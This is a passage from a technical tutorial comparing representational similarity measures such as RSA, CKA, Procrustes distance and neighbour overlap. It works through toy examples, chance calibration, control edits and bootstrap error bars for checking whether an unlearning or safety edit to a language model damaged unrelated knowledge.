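The choice of distance function also limits what RSA can detect. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) explains that a transformation that leaves the distance matrix unchanged must also leave the score unchanged. RSA therefore misses rotations and shifts common to all vectors when it uses Euclidean distance, and changes in vector length when it uses cosine distance. Two studies that both report "RSA" can thus have measured different things. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, point out that RSA leaves both the distance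 and the type of correlation to the analyst, so a report should state both.

Spearman RSA replaces each distance with its rank before computing the correlation. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes it as a test of whether two models put the pairs in the same order of dissimilarity. The score is 0.74 for the collapse and 0.50 for the swap. It stays at 1 under any change that keeps the order of the distances, including one that stretches the long distances far more than the short ones.

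Ranks can also make a tiny change look larger than it is. Suppose d moves a thirtieth of the way towards c, from (4, 3) to (4, 2.9). Pearson RSA is 0.999, but Spearman RSA drops to 0.96 because the move breaks several ties between distances. Exact ties are rare in real hidden states, but nearly equal distances are common, and small changes can reorder them.

Pearson RSA has the opposite weakness. If a fifth prompt lies 100 units from each of the other four in both models, perhaps because it is in an unusual format, the swap scores 0.9999 instead of 0.50. Four of the ten distances are now 100 in both models, and they are so much longer than the rest that they almost entirely determine the correlation. Spearman RSA is 0.89, which is also too high but would be low enough to justify a closer look. Both take almost no time to compute, and a large gap between them is a reason to look for an outlying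 prompt.

Most of the computation in RSA goes into building the two matrices. With 500 prompts and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, each matrix takes about half a billion multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can do in about a second.

### Linear CKA

CKA starts from inner products instead of distances. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and it is large when both vectors are long and point the same way. Put the base model's hidden states in a table $X$ with one row per input, and the modified model's in a table $Y$. Then subtract from every column its own average, which gives $X_c$ and $Y_c$. Linear CKA is

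$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\lVert X_c^\top Y_c\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_c^\top X_c\rVert_F\,\lVert Y_c^\top Y_c\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The same number comes from taking the two $n\times n$ tables of inner products, $X_cX_c^\top$ and $Y_cY_c^\top$, and computing the cosine similarity between them as if each were one long vector. That form shows that CKA, like RSA, compares relations between inputs. The formula above is cheaper when there are more inputs than numbers in a hidden state, and the $n\times n$ form is cheaper in the usual case of a few hundred prompts.

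For the collapse, the three small tables are

$$X_c^\top X_c=\begin{pmatrix}16&0\\0&9\end{pmatrix},\quad Y_c^\top Y_c=\begin{pmatrix}16&-6\\-6&6.75\end{pmatrix},\quad X_c^\top Y_c=\begin{pmatrix}16&-6\\0&4.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Their squared entries add up to 337, 373.56 and 312.25, so

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{312.25}{\sqrt{337\times373.56}}\approx0.88.$$

Halving and mirroring both give a CKA of 1.00, and the swap gives $256/337\approx0.76$. The 256 comes entirely from the horizontal direction, which separates cooking from chemistry and which the swap leaves unchanged. The points vary less in the vertical direction, and CKA squares the variance in each direction, so losing all vertical agreement lowers the score by only $81/337$.

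That weighting can hide large changes. With the outlying fifth prompt added, CKA for the swap is 0.999999, even closer to 1 than Pearson RSA. Khaous and Wisniewski also cite Davari and colleagues, who could move CKA to arbitrary values while barely changing what a network computes.

CKA does not change if all the hidden states rotate, reflect, shift together or scale by the same factor. *POUR*, a paper on unlearning in image classifiers, gives short proofs for scaling and rotation. If $Y=cX$, a factor of $c^2$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. If $Y=XR$ for a rotation $R$, then $YY^\top=XRR^\top X^\top=XX^\top$, so the inner products do not change. However, *POUR* writes the formula without subtracting the averages. Omitting this step would raise the swap's score from 0.76 to 0.85 in the four-prompt example, and the score would approach 1 if the whole rectangle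 lay far from the origin. Since hidden states often share a large common part, it is worth checking that a software package subtracts the averages.

### How RSA and CKA are related

Distances and inner products contain much the same information. If $K_{ij}$ is the inner product of inputs $i$ and $j$, then, as *Representational models* sets out,

$$d_{ij}^2=K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij},\qquad d^{\cos}_{ij}=1-\frac{K_{ij}}{\sqrt{K_{ii}K_{jj}}}.$$

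Both kinds of distance therefore come from a single table of inner products. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) treats CKA and RSA as closely related ways to compare such tables.

Williams showed an exact version of this resemblance. Double centring a table of squared Euclidean distances, which means adjusting it so that every row and column sums to zero, gives $-2$ times the table of centred inner products. The factor of $-2$ applies to both models and cancels, so the cosine similarity of two double-centred tables of squared distances is exactly linear CKA. He argues that centring the table matters, while the choice between distances and inner products is superficial.

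The swap shows how much depends on this. The squared distances are 9, 16 and 25 in both models, and only their arrangement differs:

| Treatment of the squared distances | Score for the swap |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the raw tables | 0.92 |
| Cosine similarity after double centring (linear CKA) | 0.76 |
| Pearson correlation over the six pairs | 0.37 |

The raw tables score high because all distances are positive, so any two tables of distances point in roughly the same direction. Williams notes that with three points in a plane, this version of RSA can't fall below one third, even when CKA is zero. Pearson correlation avoids this by subtracting the average distance, but it also leaves out the diagonal, where the distance from each input to itself is always zero. Double centring turns those zeros into −12.5 here. These entries are the same before and after the swap and contribute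 625 of the 1,024 in CKA's numerator, which is why CKA is so much higher than Pearson correlation on the same numbers.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, compare the two scores in more general terms. Their paper is about matching artificial networks to brains, and their RSA is a Pearson correlation between inner products, not between distances. Both scores begin with the table $K$ and then discard part of it:

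- Linear CKA discards anything of the form $a_i+a_j$, meaning one amount for the row plus one for the column. Shifting every hidden state by the same vector $m$ changes the table in just this way, because $(h_i+m)\cdot(h_j+m)=h_i\cdot h_j+h_i\cdot m+h_j\cdot m+m\cdot m$. CKA therefore can't register a common shift, but a correlation between raw inner products usually does.
- Their RSA discards the diagonal, which contains the squared length of each hidden state, and the average of the other entries. If one hidden state gains a component at right angles to all the others, only its diagonal entry changes. CKA registers that and their RSA does not.

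RSA on Euclidean distances falls between the two. It doesn't change when all the hidden states shift together, but it does change when one moves away from the rest, since all the distances to that input grow. It barely changes if every hidden state moves away from all the others at once. Suppose an edit gives the hidden state of each of the four prompts an extra component of length 5 in a new direction of its own. Every squared distance then grows by 50. Pearson RSA is exactly 1 on squared distances and 0.998 on ordinary distances, while CKA drops to 0.89. The average distance more than doubles, from 4 to 8.2, so reporting it would reveal the change. An edit could have a similar effect if it added unrelated noise to every hidden state, because random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are almost at right angles to one another.

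RSA and CKA scores usually rise and fall together. Yamins and Nayebi show that when an edit strengthens or duplicates a feature, the same new weight enters both formulas. But the formulas use that weight differently, so the two scores can rank models in different orders. Soni and colleagues, cited by Yamins and Nayebi, found a correlation of 0.64 between RSA and CKA across a collection of models.

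A low score of either kind does not prove that the model behaves differently. Yamins and Nayebi construct two networks that both depend on the same two features. One has $M$ copies of the first feature and a single copy of the second, while the other has the numbers reversed. The next layer divides its weights among the copies, so both networks compute exactly the same function, yet their CKA is

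$$\frac{2M}{M^2+1},$$

which is 0.20 for ten copies and approaches zero as $M$ grows. Fine-tuning does not copy neurons, but it could do something similar by making one feature larger and shrinking the weights that read it.

### Procrustes distance

Orthogonal Procrustes analysis compares the hidden states directly, after finding the rotation or reflection that makes them fit best:

$$d_{\text{Proc}}=\min_{Q}\,\lVert X_c-Y_cQ\rVert_F,$$

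where $Q$ can be any combination of rotations and reflections. It requires hidden states of the same length in both models, as *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) notes, and a base model and its modified version satisfy that automatically. There is no need to search for $Q$, because a standard calculation, the singular value decomposition of $X_c^\top Y_c$, gives the answer directly. If $s_1,s_2,\dots$ are the singular values, which measure how strongly the two sets of hidden states vary together along each shared direction, then

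$$d_{\text{Proc}}^2=\lVert X_c\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y_c\rVert_F^2-2\sum_i s_i.$$

For the swap, the singular values are 16 and 0, so the squared distance is $25+25-32=18$ and the distance is 4.24. The distance is 2.24 for the collapse and 0 for mirroring. Halving gives 2.5 because plain Procrustes distance depends on overall scale. Many researchers remove this dependence by first dividing each table by its own size, as *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) does. Halving then also gives 0.

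The singular values also link this score to CKA. As Yamins and Nayebi point out, the numerator of CKA adds up their squares, $\sum_i s_i^2$, while Procrustes adds up the values themselves, so weak directions count for more in Procrustes than in CKA. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that when linear CKA is close enough to 1, the Procrustes error after rescaling must be small. In the general case, though, their bound on this error shrinks only with the fourth root of $1-\text{CKA}$. CKA must be ten thousand times closer to 1 to make the bound ten times smaller, so the mismatch can still be noticeable at a CKA of 0.99.

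Procrustes distance has two practical advantages. First, it obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from the base model to the final model is never more than the distance from the base model to an intermediate checkpoint plus the distance from that checkpoint to the final model. Khaous and Wisniewski note that neither RSA nor CKA is a true distance in this sense. Second, it gives a residual for each input, which is that input's drift after removing the rotation shared by all inputs.

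In the swap, however, the remainders are ambiguous. Without any rotation, a and b fit perfectly and c and d are each off by 3. If we mirror the modified model's figure, c and d fit perfectly and a and b are each off by 3, so the total is the same. The distance matrix is ambiguous too, because swapping the two cooking prompts would have produced the same six distances as swapping the two chemistry prompts. The distances show that the relation between the pairs has changed, but not which pair moved. More prompts usually resolve this, because those that kept their relations to most of the others probably did not move. Same-input drift can also help, as long as the edit has not rotated the whole space.

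Applying the decomposition to the full table takes on the order of $4{,}096^3$, or 69 billion, operations. With only 500 prompts, one can first express each model's hidden states in at most 499 dimensions without changing any distance, and the decomposition then takes little computation.

### Neighbour overlap

RSA, CKA and Procrustes all add up contributions from the whole probe set. Neighbour overlap looks only at which inputs are closest to each one. If $N_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of input $i$ in the base model and $N'_k(i)$ is the same set in the modified model, then

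$$\text{overlap}_k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k(i)\cap N'_k(i)|}{k}.$$

A score of 1 means that every input has kept all its neighbours. Gröger and colleagues, who call this score mutual k-nearest neighbours, explain that it depends only on the order of the distances from each point, so changes that preserve the neighbour sets don't affect it. Halving and mirroring therefore give a score of 1.

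With $k=1$, so do the collapse and the swap. In the base model, the nearest neighbour of each cooking prompt is the other cooking prompt, and the same goes for chemistry. Neither edit changes that. With $k=2$, each prompt's second neighbour comes from the other subject. The swap changes that neighbour for all four prompts, so the overlap falls to 0.50. The collapse creates ties, since a is now equally far from c and d, and the overlap is 0.75 if one breaks the ties at random. (Four prompts are far too few for real use, because unrelated models would average $k/(n-1)$, or 0.67.)

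The choice of $k$ therefore determines which changes the score can detect. Suppose the probe set consists of tight, well-separated groups of ten prompts. If an edit shuffles the prompts within each group, the overlap at $k=3$ would fall sharply, but the overlap at $k=9$ would still be 1 because each prompt's nine nearest neighbours are still the other members of its group. If an edit instead rearranges whole groups without changing the distances within them, the overlap can fall only at $k=10$ or higher. It makes sense to report the overlap for one $k$ well below the number of prompts on a topic and another somewhat above it.

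RSA can stay high when an edit shuffles the points within each group, as in Wu and Khosla's simulation, because long distances dominate the score. Neighbour overlap with a small $k$ can detect this shuffling because it compares only each point's nearest neighbours. It also gives a separate value for each input.

Papers define the overlap either as the share of neighbours kept, $s$, or as the Jaccard score, which is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours in the two sets combined. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, uses the Jaccard score. This score equals $s/(2-s)$, so an input that keeps half its neighbours scores 0.5 on the first definition and 0.33 on the second. Both definitions use the distance matrices already computed for RSA, so the only extra work is sorting each row.

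### Gromov-Wasserstein distance

All the scores so far rely on knowing that row 17 in one matrix and row 17 in the other belong to the same prompt. Gromov-Wasserstein distance does not need this, because it searches for the matching between the two sets of points that makes their pairwise distances agree as closely as possible.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*, used the Gromov-Wasserstein distance to translate words between languages such as English and French, using only each language's word vectors and no dictionary. A word and its translation tend to have similar distances to the other words in their own languages, so the matching that best preserves distances can serve as a translation.

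Let $\Gamma_{ij}$ be the amount of weight that the matching assigns from point $i$ in the first set to point $j$ in the second. Every point has a total weight of $1/n$, which the matching may split among several partners. With $D$ and $D'$ as the two distance matrices and a squared-error loss,

$$\text{GW}=\min_{\Gamma}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\tfrac12\,(D_{ik}-D'_{jl})^2\,\Gamma_{ij}\,\Gamma_{kl}.$$

Each term asks how badly the distance between $i$ and $k$ would fit if $i$ became $j$ and $k$ became $l$.

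In the swap example, matching each prompt with itself leaves four of the six distances off by 1. The sum counts each pair in both orders, so it has eight nonzero terms of $\tfrac12\times1\times\tfrac1{16}$, for a total of 0.25. But the minimisation also allows matching c with d and d with c. All six distances then agree exactly, so the Gromov-Wasserstein distance is zero, even though the modified model has the bleach question where the vinegar question used to be.

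That freedom is essential for translation, where nobody knows the matching in advance. In a before-and-after check, the developer already knows the matching because both models receive the same prompts. Rematching the inputs discards this information and can hide real changes, so the matching should stay fixed. There is then nothing left to minimise, and the formula reduces to half the average squared difference between the two matrices.

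Gromov-Wasserstein distance detects the collapse, because no rematching can separate two points that now coincide. It also detects when all distances are halved, unless you first divide each matrix by its average or median distance, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest.

It is also the hardest of the six to compute reliably. The sum has $n^4$ terms, or 62.5 billion for 500 prompts. Rearranging it reduces this to about $2n^3$ operations, or 250 million, for each step of the search. But the problem is not convex, so the search can end at a matching that is not the best one. When each point must have exactly one partner, this is essentially the quadratic assignment problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

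### Persistent homology

Persistent homology describes the shape of a set of points by recording what happens as a distance threshold grows. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare language models' hidden states on normal and adversarial inputs, and explains the usual construction. The threshold starts at zero, with all the points separate. As it rises, a line joins any two points whose distance it has passed, and a triangle is filled in as soon as all three of its sides are present. Separate clusters merge, and loops appear and later fill in. Each cluster or loop is recorded as a bar running from the threshold where it appears to the one where it disappears, and the full set of bars is called a barcode.

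For the rectangle of four prompts, the record is short:

| Threshold | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Four separate points, so four clusters |
| 3 | a joins b, and c joins d, leaving two clusters |
| 4 | a joins c, and b joins d, leaving one cluster whose four sides enclose a loop |
| 5 | The diagonals appear, the triangles fill in and the loop disappears |

The barcode therefore has two cluster bars that end at 3, one that ends at 4, one that never ends, and a loop that lasts from 4 to 5. After the collapse, one cluster bar ends at 0 because two of the points coincide. The loop is gone because the three remaining locations form a triangle that fills in as soon as its last side appears. Halving the distances halves every number in the barcode, but the ratio of the threshold where the loop disappears to the threshold where it appears stays at 1.25. Fay and colleagues also measure ratios of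 this kind because such ratios do not depend on scale.

Neither mirroring nor the swap changes the barcode, which records that two clusters merged at a threshold of 4 but not which prompts were in them. Persistent homology therefore also discards which input is which. Fay and colleagues did not need that information because they were comparing the overall shapes of two different collections of inputs. A check for unintended damage does need it, because the prompts about vaccines could swap positions with those about cookery without changing the barcode.

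Two barcodes may have different numbers of bars, so Fay and colleagues made them comparable by reducing each one to 41 numbers, such as the average threshold at which clusters merge, the number of loops and the total length of the bars. Tracking loops can also take a lot of computation because it involves triangles. There are about 20.7 million possible triangles among 500 points and more than 11 billion among 4,096. To limit the work, Fay and colleagues drew 64 random subsamples of 4,096 hidden states for each condition.

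### A default choice

Here are the results for all four edits. The last row is the average distance in the modified model divided by the average distance in the base model:

| Score | Halving | Mirroring | Collapse | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson RSA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Spearman RSA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Procrustes distance | 2.50 | 0 | 2.24 | 4.24 |
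| Neighbour overlap, $k=1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=2$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein distance | above 0 | 0 | above 0 | 0 |
| Persistent homology | barcode shrinks | no change | loop disappears | no change |
| Ratio of average distances | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Mirroring changes none of the scores, which is what we want from a comparison of pairwise structure. The swap gets the lowest RSA of the four edits, but it does not change the scores from the two methods that ignore which input is which.

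The measures in different rows use different scales. Khaous and Wisniewski measured how well speech models reproduce the known acoustic arrangement of vowels, and compared the scores of untrained networks with the score for a perfect match. The gap was 0.50 for RSA, 0.33 for CKA and 0.17 for Procrustes. A drop of 0.05 is therefore 10% of the range for RSA, but about 15% for CKA and 29% for Procrustes, so a threshold for RSA should not be reused for CKA.

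A defensible default for a before-and-after check is to use RSA and neighbour overlap, and to report overall scale separately. RSA keeps the inputs matched and responds to changes anywhere in the matrix, while neighbour overlap detects local changes that RSA can miss. Neither detects a uniform expansion or contraction, which the ratio of average distances measures. This ratio should come from Euclidean distances even if RSA and neighbour overlap use centred cosine distance, as recommended earlier for the main comparison, because cosine distance ignores vector length. CKA is worth adding when a developer wants to compare results with published work, much of which reports only CKA.

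The choice of score may matter less than the choice of inputs. In the vowel study, which covered 15 languages, trained speech models scored 0.0545 higher on RSA than simple measurements of the sound. Changing which vowel categories were compared, while keeping their number fixed, changed that gap by 0.146 on average. When Khaous and Wisniewski instead switched between RSA, CKA and Procrustes, the gap kept the same sign and was of similar size on each score's own scale. Comparing vowels is very different from comparing questions about vaccines, but a developer with limited time would probably gain more from a second probe set than from a fourth score.

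| Score | What it detects | What it ignores | Cost for $n$ inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson RSA | Changes in the relative sizes of distances | Overall scale, and a constant added to every distance | Low, about $n^2$ distances |
| Spearman RSA | Changes in the order of distances | Any stretching that keeps the order | Low, plus sorting |
| Linear CKA | Changes in centred inner products, mostly along the directions that vary most | Rotation, common shifts and overall scale | Low, about $n^2$ inner products |
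| Procrustes distance | Movement that no shared rotation or reflection can explain | Rotation and common shifts, and scale if one normalises | Moderate, one matrix decomposition |
| Neighbour overlap | Inputs gaining or losing close neighbours | Exact distances, and everything beyond the $k$ nearest | Low, plus sorting |
| Gromov-Wasserstein distance | Changes in the set of distances that no rematching can undo | Which input is which | High, repeated steps of about $n^3$ |
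| Persistent homology | Clusters merging and loops appearing or vanishing | Which input is which | High, up to about $n^3$ triangles |
| Ratio of average distances | Uniform expansion or contraction | The whole pattern of distances | Negligible |

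## Deciding whether a difference is large enough to matter

An RSA of 0.93 could be a sign of damage after a small edit but normal after a long training run, so a developer has to know what score the same probe set would have produced if nothing had gone wrong. Many papers compare their scores with chance instead, which is easier to compute, but a damaged model can still score well above chance.

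### The score that chance would give

The Mantel test (1967) estimates the score that two unrelated distance matrices would get. The developer keeps one matrix fixed and shuffles the input labels in the other, giving each row and its matching column the same new label. The distances stay the same, but the row labelled with an egg question may now hold the distances of the bleach question. Repeating this many times gives a range of chance scores. *Invariant recognition drives neural representations of action sequences* (2016) compared computer models with brain recordings of people watching videos. It used 100 shuffles per model and took the highest score from all the shuffles as the chance level.

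The permutation test needs more than a handful of inputs. The four prompt labels in the earlier example can be ordered in 24 ways. For the swap, 12 of these orders give a Pearson RSA of at least 0.50, so its actual score of 0.50 is no evidence of agreement. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence, because 4 of the 24 orders leave the rectangle's distances unchanged.

Gröger and colleagues extended the idea to any similarity score and call it null calibration. They shuffle the inputs of one model $K$ times, compute a score $s^{(k)}$ after each shuffle, and compare these with the real score $s$:

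$$p=\frac{1+\#\{k: s^{(k)}\ge s\}}{K+1}.$$

They also put all $K+1$ scores in order and find the value $\tau$ that only about 5% of them exceed. For a score whose maximum is 1, the calibrated version is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right),$$

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 still means perfect agreement. They recommend at least 200 shuffles. This takes little time for RSA, CKA and neighbour overlap, because each shuffle only relabels a matrix that already exists. For CKA, 200 shuffles added 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on a single graphics card.

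The chance level turned out to depend heavily on the score:

| Score | Chance level for $n$ inputs and hidden states of $d$ numbers | Example with $n=500$, $d=4{,}096$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Grows with $d/n$ | About 0.89 |
| Neighbour overlap | $k/(n-1)$, whatever the width | 0.02 for $k=10$ |
| RSA | Near zero, whatever the width | About 0 |

The formula for neighbour overlap holds because, if the two models are unrelated, each of an input's $k$ neighbours in one model has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of being among its $k$ neighbours in the other.

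Searching over layers raises chance scores further. Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of unrelated models, compared every layer of one with every layer of the other, and kept the highest CKA. It was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two because there were more pairs to choose from. They correct for this by applying the same shuffle to all layers, taking the maximum again, and comparing the real maximum with the maxima from repeated shuffles. A before-and-after check usually compares each layer only with its counterpart and looks for the lowest score, so checking more layers lowers the minimum expected by chance.

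### Why CKA starts so high

Suppose every hidden state consists of $d$ independent random numbers with variance 1. Such data are isotropic, meaning they vary equally in all directions. In the table of inner products, each diagonal entry is the squared length of one hidden state, which is close to $d$. The other entries average zero and are typically about $\sqrt d$ in size. A second, unrelated model has the same kind of table.

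CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables. The off-diagonal entries are unrelated, so their products roughly cancel. But the $n$ diagonal entries are large and positive in both tables, and together they add about $nd^2$ to the numerator. The squared size of each table is about $nd^2+n^2d$, so

$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d}=\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 4,096 dimensions and 500 inputs, this is $4{,}096/4{,}596\approx0.89$, even though the models have nothing in common. It would be 0.98 with 100 inputs, 0.50 with 4,096 and 0.09 with 40,000. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) cites an approximation from earlier statistical work that reduces to almost the same formula, $d/(d+n+1)$, when the two widths are equal.

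Murphy and colleagues also found the bias in real data. They compared two image classifiers with brain recordings of people looking at pictures, then shuffled the brain data so that the pictures no longer matched. Ordinary CKA was the same before and after the shuffle for magnetoencephalography, and only slightly higher with the correct matching for functional MRI.

For this check, the more serious problem is that the same bias can hide damage. If $c$ is the CKA that an unlimited number of isotropic inputs would give, extending the calculation above gives

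$$1-\text{CKA}\approx\frac{n}{n+d}\,(1-c).$$

With 500 inputs, the measured CKA falls below 1 by only about 11% of the true shortfall, so a true CKA of 0.50 appears as 0.95, and in a band of 100 inputs it appears as 0.99. A developer could easily take either number as reassurance. Gröger and colleagues proved that with a fixed number of inputs, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, even if the true agreement is low.

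Real hidden states are not isotropic, because they vary far more in some directions than in others. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction, the calculation still works approximately if we replace $d$ with an effective number of dimensions,

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

With an effective dimension of 50, chance CKA for 500 inputs would be only 0.09, so 0.89 is at the high end for this width. Shuffling the actual hidden states gives the real chance level.

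Using more inputs lowers chance CKA, but getting it down to 0.1 in the isotropic case would take about 37,000 inputs. Debiased CKA is more practical. It leaves out the diagonal entries and corrects the centring accordingly, which gives a score between −1 and 1 that averages about zero for unrelated data. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, it closely matched their calibrated CKA. RSA never uses the diagonal, which is another reason to prefer it as the default.

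### Why chance is the wrong comparison

Because the modified model began as a copy of the base model, showing that the two are more alike than chance tells us little. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of language and image models on 1,024 captioned pictures. Every pair scored significantly above chance, and most reached the lowest $p$-value that 500 shuffles can give. If a model trained only on text and one trained only on images pass this test, a language model that has lost its knowledge of vaccines will also pass it when compared with the original.

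The Mantel test is still a good check for bugs. If a base model and its modified version score no better than chance, the code most likely saved the prompts in a different order for each model.

A stricter version shuffles inputs only within their own topic. Gröger and colleagues recommend such restricted shuffles for data that come in groups, since the usual test assumes that all inputs are interchangeable. A high score after such a shuffle, as in Wu and Khosla's simulation, means that much of the agreement comes from broad topics alone. A real score well above the shuffled ones means that the modified model has also kept some finer distinctions, such as those between different vaccine questions. But a model could lose half of these distinctions and still score above the shuffles, so passing this test is also only a minimum requirement.

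### References that match the question

The developer wants to know whether this edit changed the pairwise structure more than a harmless edit would have. Four comparisons are useful here, and they differ in how much work they take and which explanations they can rule out.

The baseline that takes the least compute is a second run of the base model. Rounding errors can differ with the batch size, the padding or the hardware, so the second run should vary these. In *MENTIS*, Saha, Raina and colleagues (2026) studied language models before and after preference training, mainly by measuring torsion, which captures how internal directions turn from one layer to the next. When they compared a model with itself, torsion changed by less than $10^{-4}$. They conclude that neither numerical instability nor trivial variation between checkpoints explains the changes they found after preference training.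 The comparison does rule out numerical instability, but it can't rule out variation between checkpoints because it used only one checkpoint. For a distance check, the RSA between the two runs should be almost exactly 1. If it isn't, the developer should fix the measurement before interpreting anything else.

A harmless control edit is more informative. The developer trains the base model on ordinary text about unrelated subjects, with the same optimiser and the same trainable layers as the real edit. For RMU, that means updating the same three layers. For a safety run on 2,000 examples, the control could be 2,000 ordinary questions with helpful answers in the same chat format. The control should also match the real edit in size, measured by the number of training steps, the total change in the weights, or the average drift on the probe set. Total weight change is probably the best default,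 because a step of gradient ascent can move the weights much further than a step of ordinary training, and matching on drift would remove part of the effect the check is meant to measure. The developer must also confirm with benchmarks that the control did no harm. No published study seems to have calibrated distance comparisons this way after unlearning in a language model, so the recommendation rests on general principles of experimental design.

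Repeating the real edit with several random seeds also helps. The seed changes the order of the training examples and, in RMU, the random target direction. *POUR* argues that similarities between pairs of inputs vary far less across seeds than the raw coordinates do, so changing the seed should affect a pairwise score less than it affects same-input drift. If the near band changes under every seed, the method is responsible, but a change under only one seed is probably due to chance. Agreement between seeds doesn't show that the change is harmless, since every run may cause the same damage.

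The fourth reference is a model retrained without the forget set, which shows how much change would be legitimate. Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, used one to test whether unlearning leaves traces of the deleted records. They worked with ten tables of data, such as medical and credit records, and small networks with two hidden layers. Let $\cos(x)$ be the cosine similarity between the hidden states of record $x$ in the unlearned and the retrained network. Their main measure is

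$$M_2=\underset{x\in F}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(x)-\underset{x\in R}{\text{median}}\,\cos(x),$$

where $F$ is the forget set and $R$ the retain set. The original and retrained networks start from the same seed, so that their coordinates are comparable. Subtracting the retain set's median allows for the general difference between the two networks, and $M_2$ should be zero if unlearning worked as well as retraining. Cosma and Finke confirmed that independently retrained networks can reach this value. Four unlearning methods passed the usual tests on the networks' outputs, but $M_2$ showed significant traces in 10 of 12 combinations of method and forget-set size.

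The traces were small, and the choice of baseline affected how clearly they showed up. When Cosma and Finke replaced the retain set's median with its mean in a simpler pooled test, the number of significant results fell from 12 of 12 to 3 of 12, and five changed sign. A developer should therefore settle such details before looking at the edited model.

$M_2$ measures traces of forgotten records, but the same design would work for benign inputs, with the near band replacing the forget set and the distant band replacing the retain set. For pairwise structure, the developer could compare the RSA between the modified and the retrained model with the RSA between two retrained models that differ only in their seeds. Retraining a large model from scratch is rarely affordable. On TOFU, the model learns the invented biographies during a short fine-tuning run, so the developer only has to repeat that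 run without the forget set. Models learn virology during the main training, so a retrained model for comparison would usually require repeating that training.

### Error bars

A probe set is a sample of possible harmless questions, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) recommends the bootstrap for estimating this variation. The method draws a new sample of the same size from the probe set, with replacement, and recomputes the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores give an approximate confidence interval.

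It is essential to resample inputs and not pairs. Five hundred inputs make 124,750 pairs, but each input takes part in 499 of them, so one odd prompt affects 499 distances at once. If the data contain about as much independent information as 500 observations, treating the pairs as independent makes the error bars too narrow by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{124{,}750/500}\approx16.$$

Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, set out the correct procedure for RSA:

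1. Draw 500 inputs with replacement. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Take the corresponding rows and columns from both distance matrices.
3. Leave out every entry that compares an input with a copy of itself.
4. Recompute the score, and repeat from the first step.

The third step, leaving out pairs of copies, matters even though they make up only about one pair in 500, because their distance is exactly zero in both models. Suppose the other distances average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is plausible because distances in high dimensions tend to be similar. The zeros then lie ten standard deviations below the average in both matrices, and including them would raise a correlation of 0.50 to about 0.58. Schütt and colleagues confirmed in simulations that leaving them out gives a good estimate of how much the results vary with new stimuli.

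Copies cause more trouble for neighbour overlap because each becomes the other's nearest neighbour. A simple alternative is to draw smaller samples without replacement. For example, *Invariant recognition drives neural representations of action sequences* repeatedly drew 30 of its 50 videos. If the probe set contains several paraphrases of each question, the developer should draw whole questions with all their paraphrases, because paraphrases of the same question are not independent either.

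The developer should score the real edit and the control on the same resampled inputs and record the difference between the two scores. Some prompts are unstable under any kind of training, and taking the difference cancels much of their effect.

There is a further complication if the developer resamples both inputs and training seeds. Schütt and colleagues studied the equivalent problem with stimuli and human subjects, and showed that resampling both at once counts the measurement noise three times. If $V_{\text{inputs}}$, $V_{\text{seeds}}$ and $V_{\text{both}}$ are the variances from resampling inputs alone, seeds alone and both together, their corrected estimate is approximately

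$$V=2\,(V_{\text{inputs}}+V_{\text{seeds}})-V_{\text{both}}.$$

With only three or four seeds, it is simpler and more honest to show each seed's result separately.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose that a developer has run five harmless control edits. If the real edit were just as harmless, its score would still be the lowest of the six one time in six. It would take 19 controls to bring this down to one in 20. With fewer, the developer has to assume something about the shape of the distribution. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ across five controls, a new harmless edit should fall below

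$$m-2.13\,s\sqrt{1+\tfrac15}\approx m-2.3\,s$$

only 5% of the time. The factor 2.13 comes from Student's $t$-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty of an estimate based on five runs. Here is an invented example:

| Band | Mean RSA of five controls | Standard deviation | Lower limit | RSA after the real edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.969 | 0.005 | 0.957 | 0.910 |
| Same domain | 0.974 | 0.004 | 0.965 | 0.961 |
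| Distant | 0.980 | 0.004 | 0.971 | 0.975 |

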